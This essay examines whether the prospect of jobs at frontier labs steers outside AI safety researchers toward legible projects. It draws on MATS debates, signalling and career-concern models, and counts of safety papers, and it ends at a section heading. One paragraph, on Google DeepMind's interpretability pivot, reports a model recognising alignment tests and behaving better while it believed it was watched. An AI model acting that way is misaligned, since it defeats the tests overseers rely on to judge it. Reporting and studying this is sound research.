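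Habryka argued that a programme leading to jobs at organisations that just want machine-learning researchers will attract the most applicants, because those organisations have the most money and their jobs are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world. He guessed that more of MATS's mentors now wanted machine-learning skill and little else. If so, their ratings of fellows could rise while the fellows' understanding of the wider problem declined. Kidd had pointed to MATS's falling acceptance rate, but this did not reassure Habryka, because more competition for places also means more people trying to look good on whatever MATS measures.

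Kidd disputed the claim about half the fellows but accepted much of the explanation. He agreed that mentors increasingly cared about the ability to carry out research, usually in machine learning, more than about strategy, which here means understanding which risks matter and what might reduce them. He called this "a feature, not a bug". In his view, several of the mentors Habryka admired also thought that people could learn strategy on the job. MATS had repeatedly organised workshops and reading groups on strategy, he added, but fellows showed less interest in them than in its seminars. (Richard Ngo, a MATS mentor, raised a related concern about pressure to produce legible work.)

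The other evidence doesn't clearly favour Kidd or Habryka. A participant in two MATS cohorts wrote in the same discussion that some fellows in the later one seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Kidd said that mentors' ratings had consistently increased, but average ratings on the anonymous website stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which supports neither the improvement Kidd described nor the decline Habryka described. Mentors may also judge fellows against others in the same cohort, so the average could stay level even if quality changed. They rate knowledge of AI safety separately from research execution, but mentors who rate a fellow highly on one tend to rate them highly on everything, so the ratings can't show whether execution improved at the expense of understanding. Kidd also cited rising scores on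 the coding test, which is weak evidence if the test doesn't predict how fellows perform.

Even if Habryka is right about the cohorts, he has mainly described selection. MATS could fill its places with machine-learning engineers who had never planned to do anything else. There would be an audition effect only if some applicants dropped or avoided work on strategy because they thought it wouldn't get them in. They have some reason to do so, since the composite has no component for strategic knowledge, although MATS scored applicants' rankings of AI risks separately.

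### Will automation change what employers want?

Kidd expects that mentors may come to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over some of the work of running experiments. He also thinks that growing organisations will need more people who can manage others, and that AI agents will make theoretical ideas easier to test, which would raise the value of people who are good at inventing them. Habryka doubted that Kidd's categories of researcher captured much of importance. But Kidd's basic argument is plausible, because if an AI system can code and run an experiment overnight, a researcher's advantage is knowing which experiment to run and whether to believe the result.

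Some changes at MATS during 2026 fit this prediction. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in the autumn, and its tracks for winter 2027 include one for strategy and forecasting. The founder track is weak evidence about automation, because Kidd had already argued for more founders for other reasons. The applicant who joined OpenAI's stream also took a coding test that focused on evaluating a language model's output, with an AI assistant to help. That is closer to supervising an AI system than the algorithm puzzles programmers usually face in interviews.

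Employers still test technical execution, however. Anthropic required fluent Python in its 2026 advertisement, and Megastream's mentors set a five-hour engineering test. Technical execution made up more than a third of MATS's composite score.

It is also unclear whether judgement will remain a human task. In summer 2026, 393 empirical applicants took a research-taste test built around a fictional scenario. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite did for the same people. MATS flagged 24 of the test-takers for misusing AI tools. Their average score was 64, the same as for applicants graded "exceeds expectations", but mentors ranked only three of them. Some of the 24 may have been strong enough to do well without AI, so their scores don't prove that AI has good research taste. But the scores suggest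 that a written test of judgement could soon be as easy to outsource to AI as a coding exercise, which would give employers another reason to rely on interviews and personal recommendations.

Research taste is also narrower than strategy. A fellow can be excellent at choosing the next interpretability experiment without ever asking whether interpretability is the right thing to work on. Even if labs start to care less about coding and more about taste, applicants will have little reason to spend a year on that kind of question.

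## Why would the chance of a job change what someone studies?

Economists have long studied how people behave when a future employer will judge them by their past work. Three of their models are useful here: one on proving ability through effort or expense, one on reputation, and one on jobs where some tasks are easier to measure than others. These models, which are about workers, managers and teachers, can explain how an audition effect might arise among sensible people, but data are needed to establish whether it has arisen in AI safety.

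### Signalling: proving ability at a cost

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) assumes that employers cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Applicants can try to prove their ability by acquiring a signal, which is something visible such as education. A signal separates able people from the rest only if acquiring it takes them less money, time or effort. If it took everyone the same amount, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

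In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, and it doesn't make anyone better at the job. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any threshold between 1 and 2. Employers then find that educated workers are more productive, so they keep the threshold.

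Signalling can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are of each type and nobody can signal, employers pay them all the average, 1.5. With an education threshold of 1.5, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive get 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them 1.25. A higher threshold would make the more productive workers spend more without helping employers sort people better. More productive workers can still gain from signalling when they are rare. If only one worker in ten were worth 2, the average wage would be 1.1, less than the 1.25 they would keep by signalling.

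An outside researcher's signal might be a finished paper. Unlike the education in Spence's example, a paper can be useful in itself. But the number of papers applicants need could rise from one to three while the labs kept choosing much the same people. Spence also showed that a requirement can survive even when everyone meets it and employers learn nothing from it, because anyone who ignored it would lose more in wages than she saved by skipping it.

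Employers may never discover such a mistake, since they learn only about the kinds of people they hire. A lab that rejected everyone without an experimental paper would not find out how the theorists among them would have performed, so it could go on wrongly believing indefinitely that theorists make poor hires.

### Career concerns: building a reputation

Spence's workers know how productive they are. In Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which first appeared in 1982, neither the manager nor the employers know how talented she is. They all learn from her output, which is the sum of three things:

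output = talent + effort + luck

Employers see only the total. They pay her in advance, so if she cared only about this year's wage she would do no work. She works because good output makes her look talented, which raises her wage in later years.

Employers can work out how much effort to expect from a worker trying to impress them, and they allow for it when they judge her talent. If she worked less hard, they would still make the same allowance and conclude that she was less talented than she is, so she has to keep up the effort. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race. Similarly, if every applicant to a fellowship spent an extra month polishing a paper, selectors would learn to discount the polish, and anyone who skipped it would look worse.

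The pressure to impress employers is greatest when they know least about a worker's talent. If their initial information about a newcomer tells them as much as one year's output would, her first year's output has a weight of one-half in their new estimate of her talent. The second year's output has a weight of one-third, and the tenth year's only one-eleventh. As her reputation settles, she has less reason to work to improve it. If talent changes over time, however, old results go out of date and she has to keep proving herself. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected mathematical errors in this part of the paper and found that the results remained qualitatively the same.

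Holmstrom concluded that career motives can do good or harm, depending on how well the worker's interest in her reputation matches the firm's interest in its profits. For a safety researcher, the equivalent question is whether the work that most improves her reputation also does the most to reduce the risks from AI.

Holmstrom also considered how managers choose projects, which is closer to choosing what to study. A manager who proposes an investment will look more talented if it succeeds and less talented if it fails. On average these effects cancel out, so a manager who doesn't mind risk has no reason to avoid the investment. A cautious manager would rather propose nothing, but if she has to choose a project, she prefers one whose failure people would blame on something other than her.

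The problem gets worse if her superiors can't check how promising a project looked beforehand. In Holmstrom's example, even a manager who doesn't mind risk then becomes too cautious, and the only stable outcome is that nobody invests. Outside research is unlikely to reach that extreme, but a fellow whose theoretical project failed may find it just as hard to show that it was worth attempting.

### Multitasking: neglecting what nobody can measure

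Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied people who divide their attention between several tasks. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, and more time drilling the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

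The model assumes that an employer can measure one task, at least roughly, but not another, and that more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly to the worker. For a teacher who does not mind uncertain pay, the best reward for the measured task is:

reward = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. The factor k is how much effort on creative thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. With invented values of 10 for B₁, 15 for B₂ and 0.5 for k, the reward should be 2.5, far below B₁. If k rises to 0.8, the best reward is −2, so the school should discourage test preparation. When teachers dislike uncertain pay, unreliable test scores are another reason to keep rewards small.

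Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered an extreme case where the unmeasured task is essential and an hour on either task is equally tiring. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the worker to put all their effort into it, so the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. This result depends on their assumption that people will willingly do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for researchers.

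A lab that makes most of its offers to people with papers rewards the measurable part of research, even if it only wants to hire good staff. A school that puts too much weight on test scores has to deal with badly educated pupils, but a lab loses little that it would notice when an outsider drops a difficult problem, so it has less reason to worry about the side effects. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer sets the rewards and is also harmed by the neglected work, but nobody is in that position here.

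### What would a difficult project cost a fellow?

Consider an invented example. A fellow has 12 weeks and must choose between two projects. Project A, a standard experiment, has a 0.70 chance of producing a paper. Project B, an attempt to clarify a confusing theoretical question, has a 0.15 chance. A lab will make her an offer with probability 0.40 if she has a paper and 0.10 if she doesn't. Her chances of an offer are:

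Project A: 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.31

Project B: 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.145

Choosing B therefore lowers her chance of an offer by 16.5 percentage points, which is more than half. (The 31 per cent for A happens to be within the range of offer rates that Anthropic has given for its fellows.) She should still choose B if working on it is worth more to her than about a sixth of the value of an offer. Otherwise she will choose A, even if she thinks B is the more important problem and nobody at the lab objects to it.

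Now suppose hirers read drafts and failed attempts closely, and find enough good thinking in them that a person without a paper has a 0.25 chance of an offer. The chance of an offer after a paper stays at 0.40.

| | Project A | Project B | Cost of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a paper | 0.70 | 0.15 | |
| Chance of an offer when hirers rely on papers | 0.31 | 0.145 | 16.5 points |
| Chance of an offer when hirers read unfinished work | 0.355 | 0.2725 | 8.25 points |

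The cost has halved, although B is no more likely to produce a paper than before. It is the product of two differences:

cost of B = (difference in the chance of a paper) × (difference that a paper makes to the chance of an offer)

In the original case that is 0.55 × 0.30, or 0.165. Labs control how much difference a paper makes. In this example they make more offers once they read unfinished work, and they may not be able to afford the extra hires. But if the number of offers were fixed, they would have to make fewer to people with papers, and choosing B would lower a fellow's chance of an offer by even less. With nearly all fellows on A, the reduction would shrink to about 4.7 percentage points.

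Fellowships have more influence over the chance of finishing a paper. If a funded extension raised that chance from 0.15 to 0.40 for project B and left it at 0.70 for A, choosing B over A would lower the fellow's chance of a job by 9 percentage points instead of 16.5, even if the lab changed nothing. A mentor who has watched her work could also persuade a hiring manager that her failed attempt was a good one, which may be part of why the hiring managers Teichman interviewed valued recommendations so highly. The fellow herself can do little except accept the lower chance of a job or choose A.

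### Do researchers choose work this way?

The example treats a job offer as the main thing at stake, but many scientists accept lower pay for work they value. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, collected job offers to biologists who had recently finished their doctorates. Many had several offers at once, so he could compare the salaries offered to the same person. Jobs that allowed more involvement in science tended to pay less, even when he left out universities. The pattern appeared only when he compared offers to the same person, presumably because the best candidates get offers with both higher pay and more involvement in science.

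If safety researchers are like Stern's biologists, some will choose project B and accept the lower chance of an offer. But frontier labs offer access to the best models as well as high pay, so a researcher who cares only about the science might still want a lab job.

Accepting low pay can also advance a career. *Informational Hold-Up, Disclosure Policy, and Career Concerns* (Blatter and Niedermayer, 2008) models software developers who choose between open-source projects, where anyone can see their work, and closed projects, where only their employer can. A talented developer may take the worse-paid open-source job because public evidence of her talent strengthens her position when she renegotiates her wage. Similarly, a researcher who accepts a modest stipend at a non-profit may still want a lab job, particularly if the non-profit lets her publish.

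The hope of a job can also make people do more and better work. In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) asked why thousands of excellent programmers wrote software that others could use for free. They doubted that altruism was enough to explain it, since many of the beneficiaries were large companies and programmers had no obvious reason to be more generous than other people. Drawing on case studies of three projects, they argued that career concerns explained much of this effort. Work that people do partly for their reputations can be very useful. Apache, one of the three projects, ran 55 per cent of publicly observable web servers by September 1999.

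Safety research could benefit in the same way. A student who hopes to impress a lab may check her results more carefully, publish code that other researchers can use, and finish a mediocre project she would otherwise have abandoned.

Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, have since measured this behaviour among some 22,900 developers on GitHub. They separated career motives from other influences by using differences in when developers had a reason to impress employers. Developers who moved for a new job were much more active in open-source projects while searching for it. The extra activity went to projects that made them more visible and used programming languages employers value highly, but that were less directly useful.

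This is evidence that a job search changes both how much work people do and what work they choose. Some of the developers may have been learning a language for their next job, which would also explain part of the shift, and choosing a coding project for a few months is a smaller decision than choosing a research agenda. Still, the results support both Lerner and Tirole's optimism about effort and the worry that people will choose visible work over useful work.

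### Could a good judge reward originality?

The fellow's lab treats every missing paper alike. A better judge would take the difficulty of the project into account, as the employers in Holmstrom's model do. Suppose that 200 fellows try each project, and that half of them are outstanding. On project A, 80 of the 100 outstanding fellows produce a paper, and so do 60 of the others. On project B, 25 outstanding fellows and five others succeed. These invented figures match the earlier chances of 0.70 and 0.15. A lab that knew them would draw these conclusions:

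| | Chance that a fellow with a paper is outstanding | Chance that a fellow without a paper is outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 57% | 33% |
| Project B | 83% | 44% |

Failure at B damages a fellow's reputation less than failure at A, and success at B helps it more. Her best choice depends on the lab's hiring standard. If the lab hires anyone who is more likely than not to be outstanding, a paper on either project is enough, and A is the safer choice. If the lab has few places and wants to be at least 75 per cent sure, only a paper on B gives her any chance.

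Strong competition can therefore favour ambitious projects, which fits the successful OpenAI MATS stream applicant's advice to avoid popular topics. But this happens only if hirers know how hard each project was and can recognise a success. They are most likely to know this in fields where they already have experts. A lab with a large interpretability team could probably recognise an original interpretability paper, but it might not recognise an equally original paper on a subject that nobody there studies.

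*Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) analyses a version of Spence's signalling model in which firms have direct but imperfect information about applicants, and some firms have better information than others. In AI safety, a better-informed employer might be a team that has already supervised the applicant. That team should need a paper less than other employers do to judge the applicant, but the applicant may still want one in case the team has no vacancy.

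### When should the effect be largest?

Under these models, the audition effect should be strongest early in a career, because one paper can change a lab's opinion of a student with no publications but not of a professor with 50. If the effect is real, some researchers should return to less marketable questions once they have a secure post or an established reputation, a change that selection alone would not produce. In AI safety, however, the difference between early-career and experienced researchers could be small. Techniques change so quickly that a five-year-old paper may be poor evidence of what its author can do now, so even experienced researchers may have to keep proving themselves.

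The effect should also grow when labs are hiring more people. If the lab in the example halved both of its offer rates, to 0.20 and 0.05, choosing B would lower the researcher's chance of an offer by 8.25 percentage points instead of 16.5. During a hiring freeze the choice would make no difference, at least until people expected the freeze to end. But if labs hired so many people that they took promising applicants without papers, the effect would shrink again. The number of vacancies is therefore a worse measure of the pressure on researchers than how much an extra paper improves an applicant's chances.

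The difficulty of judging research should also affect what applicants study, mainly when some topics are harder to judge than others. If hirers could judge interpretability papers easily but not theoretical work, applicants would have a reason to leave theory. If all research were equally hard to judge, changing topic would not help them, and they might put their effort into getting to know the right people. Lerner and Tirole conjectured in the published version of *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) that programmers have more reason to signal when their performance is more visible and reveals more about their talent. The opposite is also possible, since a very talented programmer may need only a little visible work to show her talent.

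Better tools for judging research might therefore change which topics applicants favor without removing the pressure to choose topics that are easy to assess. A new benchmark that made one neglected topic easier to assess could attract applicants to it, and some of them might come from topics that still had no benchmark. These predictions are easier to test on patent examiners and financial analysts than on AI safety researchers, because examiners' and analysts' decisions leave detailed records and many of them later join firms whose work they once judged.

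## Has it narrowed the range of outside research?

Richard Ngo, a MATS mentor, has given the most direct testimony that career incentives affect what outsiders study. He wrote that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, the fellows' careers "will benefit most from legible projects". He found a large majority of the projects at a recent MATS fellows' poster session fairly shallow. Ngo wants researchers to understand very deeply how intelligence works, and he saw few projects even heading in that direction.

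He based this on a quick look, and acknowledged that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months. A three-month deadline would favour small, well-defined projects even if no fellow wanted a job at a lab. Ngo was also writing about careers in general. A finished paper also helps a fellow get a grant or a non-profit job, so his remark is better evidence of pressure to have something to show than of pressure to please frontier labs.

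As an intern in 2017, Ngo spent three months mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. He produced some blog posts but nothing particularly legible, and he believes the experience nudged him to think more deeply afterwards. For his latest MATS stream, he chose people who seemed happy to do the same without feeling much pressure to produce anything. He didn't yet know how it would turn out. Even if it goes well, he will have found fellows who don't mind the career disadvantage, which is easier than removing it.

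A MATS applicant who was new to AI and had no doctorate or coding skills said it was "incredibly difficult" to find mentors who would let someone just think, write and be challenged until they had a thesis worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses, and the applicant was unsure whether to apply at all.

This account suggests a shortage of suitable mentors more than an audition effect, since the applicant wanted to do conceptual work and couldn't find a place to do it. MATS also limits the available topics by choosing mentors before any fellow picks a project. According to Kidd, it accepted all would-be mentors in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026. Other programmes may fill the gap, and one commenter thought that PIBBSS, a separate fellowship, sounded like the more ambitious programme that Ngo and Habryka had in mind.

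### Can work on visible problems do harm?

A narrowing of outside research is more worrying if researchers have crowded into topics that aren't the most useful. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that work on safety problems that are highly visible to company leaders and policymakers has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. He assumes that they probably won't release an AI system, or allow its release, while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but may well do so despite a problem they can't see. Solving the visible problems therefore removes their reason to wait and leaves less time to solve the rest. Dai also concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

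Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders will release a powerful system as soon as researchers solve one visible problem, which will take five years. The chance that someone has solved a hidden problem rises by 10 percentage points a year, reaching 50 per cent by the release. If more researchers help solve the visible problem in four years, leaders release the system a year earlier, when that chance is only 40 per cent. The extra researchers have made things worse, because leaders would have waited for a solution to the visible problem anyway.

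Now suppose leaders will release the system after four years whatever happens. The chance of solving the hidden problem by then is 40 per cent with or without the newcomers, who have at least fixed the visible one in time. Dai's conclusion therefore depends on whether leaders wait.

Many commenters doubted that safety problems delay releases. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied to a similar objection that his argument still applies to whichever problems would delay a release. This keeps his argument valid, but it may then cover very little research. His own examples of problems that would stop most AI companies are a model that expresses a desire to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons on demand.

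Dai also anticipated the objection, which he attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a less visible problem may first require progress on a more visible one. A commenter added that problems often become easier to work on once they are visible, because researchers can reproduce them in model organisms and test remedies.

Researchers can also join a lab to make neglected problems visible to the people there. Dai developed his argument while wondering why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, but he called this a good point and hoped Carlsmith would do more to raise such problems. If the point is right, researchers who take lab jobs could widen the range of problems that a lab takes seriously. This works only if they are still interested in the neglected problems after applying for a job without needing to mention them.

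Dai uses "legible" to mean visible to decision-makers, not easy for hirers to judge. A lab is unlikely to set up a team for a problem its leaders don't recognise, so visibility to leaders affects how many jobs exist, while how easily hirers can judge someone's work affects who gets them. A student with an excellent experiment on a problem that no leader recognises may impress every interviewer and still find no team to join. Conversely, leaders may worry a great deal about whether they can trust their safety tests, but be unable to tell good conceptual work on that question from bad.

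The two probably overlap a good deal in practice. Dai expects that problems leaders overlook will also be harder for researchers and funders to see. When a commenter asked for examples of neglected problems, a reply quoted a philosopher who thought some of them were important but saw "not much of an appetite among AI researchers" for working on them. So a neglected topic may lack jobs, grants and mentors at the same time, and we can't tell from its neglect alone which shortage came first.

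Dai also thinks that researchers should try to move on once their problem becomes visible, if other hidden problems remain. But a job-seeker has an incentive to stay. If labs open positions when their leaders notice a problem, the people who have already built a reputation in it are best placed to get them.

### The growth of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the most discussed example of a research topic that may owe its popularity to the labs. Researchers in this field try to reverse-engineer the internal steps by which an AI model turns an input into an output. Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours, says the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years.

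*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. Some of those researchers took the term with them when they moved to Anthropic. But academics had been analysing the insides of language models since at least 2016, and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers often came from outside the study of language, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed language models might pose an existential risk, and MATS became one of their main ways into the field.

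The newcomers did follow Anthropic's lead. In 2023 the company published promising results with sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, in the hope that people can understand each one. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite 11 follow-ups from 2024 alone. This is what one would expect if outsiders were auditioning for Anthropic. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose members already worked at a frontier lab, also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, so an exciting result can attract researchers for reasons other than getting a job at a lab.

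The field's early culture doesn't fit the audition account well either. Until mid-2023, most of this work appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people opposed publishing it, for fear of helping to make AI more dangerous. Work shared this way probably added little to a conventional CV, though it may have reached the right people if lab researchers read the same forums.

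Established academics later began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to money and social context, and note that charities linked to effective altruism had granted millions of dollars for research on the topic. To some extent only the label changed, so a count of papers described as "mechanistic" would overestimate how many researchers had changed what they study.

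Dan Hendrycks's remark blaming Anthropic comes from *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), published in AI Frontiers. They review more than a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, and conclude that this record should decide how much attention interpretability receives. They don't mention jobs or offer evidence of how the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers reached outside researchers, so the influence could have come through grants alone.

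Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest that the topic appeals to mathematically inclined people who like complete, tidy explanations, so it would attract many researchers even if no lab were hiring. They recommend a rival approach that Hendrycks has helped develop, so they are not neutral.

There is better evidence that lab staff and outsiders agree on what to study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out the questions that its authors think the field should tackle. They come from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also from Apollo Research, EleutherAI, Harvard and MIT. It is unsurprising that people who draw up a research agenda together go on to study the same things. However, at least one of the authors had joined Anthropic after doing the work, so we can't rule out that some of them had a job in mind.

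Access to models may matter too. Outsiders can't examine the internals of the labs' closed models, but they can examine those of smaller models that anyone can download. A student with a modest budget can therefore do interpretability research without a lab's permission, but she can't study how millions of people use a commercial chatbot unless the company shares its data.

### What happened when Google DeepMind pulled back?

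Researchers at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Around the start of December, their team, led by Neel Nanda, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which described a wider change. The team had stopped aiming for an almost complete account of how models work. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of very powerful AI and measure its progress with "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for the real goal.

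Contrary to the team's expectations, sparse autoencoders had generally not helped detect features of a text more reliably when the data were unfamiliar. A simpler technique had meanwhile proved useful at Anthropic. The company's alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers altered its internal activity to suppress some of that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue for work that researchers can check on today's models.

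Google DeepMind's announcement is a poor test of the audition effect, because the team's scientific reasons could have persuaded outsiders whether or not they wanted a lab job. The team also said that ambitious reverse-engineering need not stop. In the summary of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it called on researchers in industry and academia to take up the new approach, so outsiders could follow the lab and still work on interpretability. Interpretability researchers could also still audition for lab jobs, since Anthropic listed the field among its mentors' research areas when it advertised for fellows in 2026.

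Outsiders were still working on the topic in 2026. MATS had interpretability streams that summer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, came out later that year, and only one of its 27 authors lists a frontier lab affiliation. Saphra, who co-wrote the survey, had predicted with Wiegreffe in 2024 that if the alignment community turned away from mechanistic interpretability, many newcomers might leave while others carried on. The survey shows that some people carried on, but nobody seems to have counted those who left. Professors with secure posts should also be the people least influenced by a lab's hiring plans.

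Some people rejected the new approach outright. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a project judged by its scores will survive if it meets the target, even if it produces no understanding. This is the teachers' problem from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with proxy tasks in place of test scores. If labs hire people who do well on proxy tasks, outsiders will have a new reason to neglect whatever the tasks don't measure.

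Commenters on Google DeepMind's announcement also disagreed about why safety research had become less ambitious. One complained that whole areas of the field no longer even aim to solve the problem of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and wondered whether effective altruism's emphasis on measurable impact had steered a generation away from basic science. Another replied that some people simply believe modest steps can reduce the risk substantially. Neither explanation depends on researchers wanting lab jobs.

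### What do counts of papers show?

The broadest recent survey of published safety research is Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines whether the field addresses harm to Black communities. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts, and identified 2,182 as safety papers. The number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers.

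Three topics account for 72 per cent of the safety papers:

| Main topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| The other 16 topics together | 601 | 27.5% |

Two of the 2,182 papers picked at random would have about a 20 per cent chance of sharing a main topic. Five topics of equal size would give the same figure, although Silva used 19. Part of this concentration comes from how Silva drew the categories, since interpretability is a single topic while model testing is spread over several.

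*Brainrot* (2026), which covers a similar set of conferences but sorts papers by the threat they address, also finds that research is concentrated, but in different topics. It counts more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, and the largest topic is information hazards. Only ten of about 18,000 papers that year dealt with threats to mental health and cognition, such as addiction and the loss of skills.

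Research can also become more concentrated without becoming narrower. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theoretical topic had five papers in 2020 and 20 in 2025. Its share of safety papers would have dropped from 15 per cent to under 2 per cent even though the number of papers on it quadrupled. Silva does report a shift over the period from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them. But a newcomer who chooses red-teaming hasn't necessarily left another topic, and with only 34 papers in 2020, there was not much research to narrow.

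The hope of a lab job doesn't easily explain which topics are rarest in Silva's count. AI control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together make up only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent of the total. Labs care about these topics, and several are specialities of MATS mentors, so we would expect job-seekers to work on them. Perhaps they did, but published on blogs or as preprints, which Silva didn't count. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason, had slightly more papers, with 37.

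Conferences have preferences too. About 94 per cent of Silva's safety papers rely on automated measurements, and fewer than 1 per cent use evidence from deployed systems. Automated scores are as easy for conference reviewers to judge as they are for people hiring at labs, and academics need to satisfy reviewers even if they never apply to a lab.

Silva doesn't separate lab staff from outsiders, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes close to doing so. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. They had largely dropped research on ethics and bias, which now came almost entirely from the universities.

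So academics kept working on a subject that the companies had abandoned. This is some evidence against the idea that outsiders in general follow the labs' priorities, but many people who study bias have probably never wanted a safety job at a frontier lab. The result also depends on what counts as safety. Silva classes bias as ethics, so Silva's safety totals leave out the research that makes universities look broad in the other study.

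Both groups neglected what happens once people start using AI systems. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers from these institutions for high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they found these subjects in 6 per cent of the universities' papers and 4 per cent of the companies'. None of the papers dealt with addiction to AI systems or the relationships people form with them.

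The hope of a lab job could contribute to this gap, since companies have little reason to recruit people who would document the harm their products do. But Strauss and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the gap at universities: companies rarely share their records of how people use their products. Poor access can't explain everything, because researchers can study whether a model reproduces copyrighted text without a company's internal records, yet the universities produced only about three papers on copyright. Strauss and colleagues may have missed some papers, since they searched titles and abstracts for set phrases.

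Companies' generative AI papers also had an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for universities' papers. Outsiders who build on well-known work will therefore often build on a lab's work, whatever their career plans. Strauss and colleagues say the shift in emphasis they found in companies' research broadly confirms earlier studies by Toner and Acharya and by Delaney and colleagues, but it doesn't show that outsiders followed.

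AI researchers also crowded into the same topics before there was much of a safety job market. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that "machine learning" not long ago mainly meant analyzing images. At one of the field's largest conferences in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any of the leading conferences on language. A few years later, many researchers had moved to language models. Any estimate of the audition effect would have to allow for researchers' tendency to follow success.

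### How could a study separate the explanations?

The best opportunity would come if a lab cut its jobs in one topic for a reason unrelated to the science, such as a budget cut or a merger of teams. Researchers would then learn that the jobs had gone without learning anything new about whether the topic was worth studying. The explanations predict different responses among outsiders already working on it:

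| Explanation | Expected response to the job cuts |
|---|---|
| Audition effect | People who want lab jobs leave the topic more often than similar people who don't |
| Selection | Both groups stay, but fewer of them get lab jobs |
| Funders | Both groups stay unless grants for the topic change |
| Mentor supply | New fellows go elsewhere if the lab's mentors withdraw, whatever jobs they want |
| Model access | Both groups stay unless the lab also restricts its models or tools |
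| Agreement | Both groups stay, because the topic is as important as before |

Such an event would be useful only if someone had already asked outside researchers where they hoped to work, and promised not to show their answers to mentors or employers. The study would also have to record projects that people considered and dropped, because a list of publications doesn't show who gave up on a difficult question. People who want lab jobs may differ from the rest in other ways, so the study should compare researchers with similar experience, funders and mentors.

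A fellowship could run an experiment without waiting for a lab to cut jobs. Before fellows chose projects, it could promise a random half of them a detailed assessment of their reasoning from a mentor the labs trust, whether or not they finished a paper. Everyone would have the same funding, choice of mentors and access to models. If the promise led more fellows to choose open-ended conceptual work, career worries had been keeping some of them from choosing it.

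If 10 per cent of fellows would normally choose such projects and the promise raised that to 25 per cent, the experiment would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with about 100 fellows in each group. To find out whether frontier labs in particular were responsible, the fellowship could add a third group whose assessments would go only to universities and non-profits. With three cohorts a year of roughly 120 fellows each, MATS could fill all three groups in about a year.

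## Does it discourage criticism of the labs?

Some people who work on AI safety reportedly hold back from criticising frontier labs to stay on good terms with them. Nobody has measured how common this is, or how often the hope of a job is the reason. Other outsiders, including some a lab would probably be glad to hire, criticise the labs harshly and by name.

### Criticising models and criticising companies

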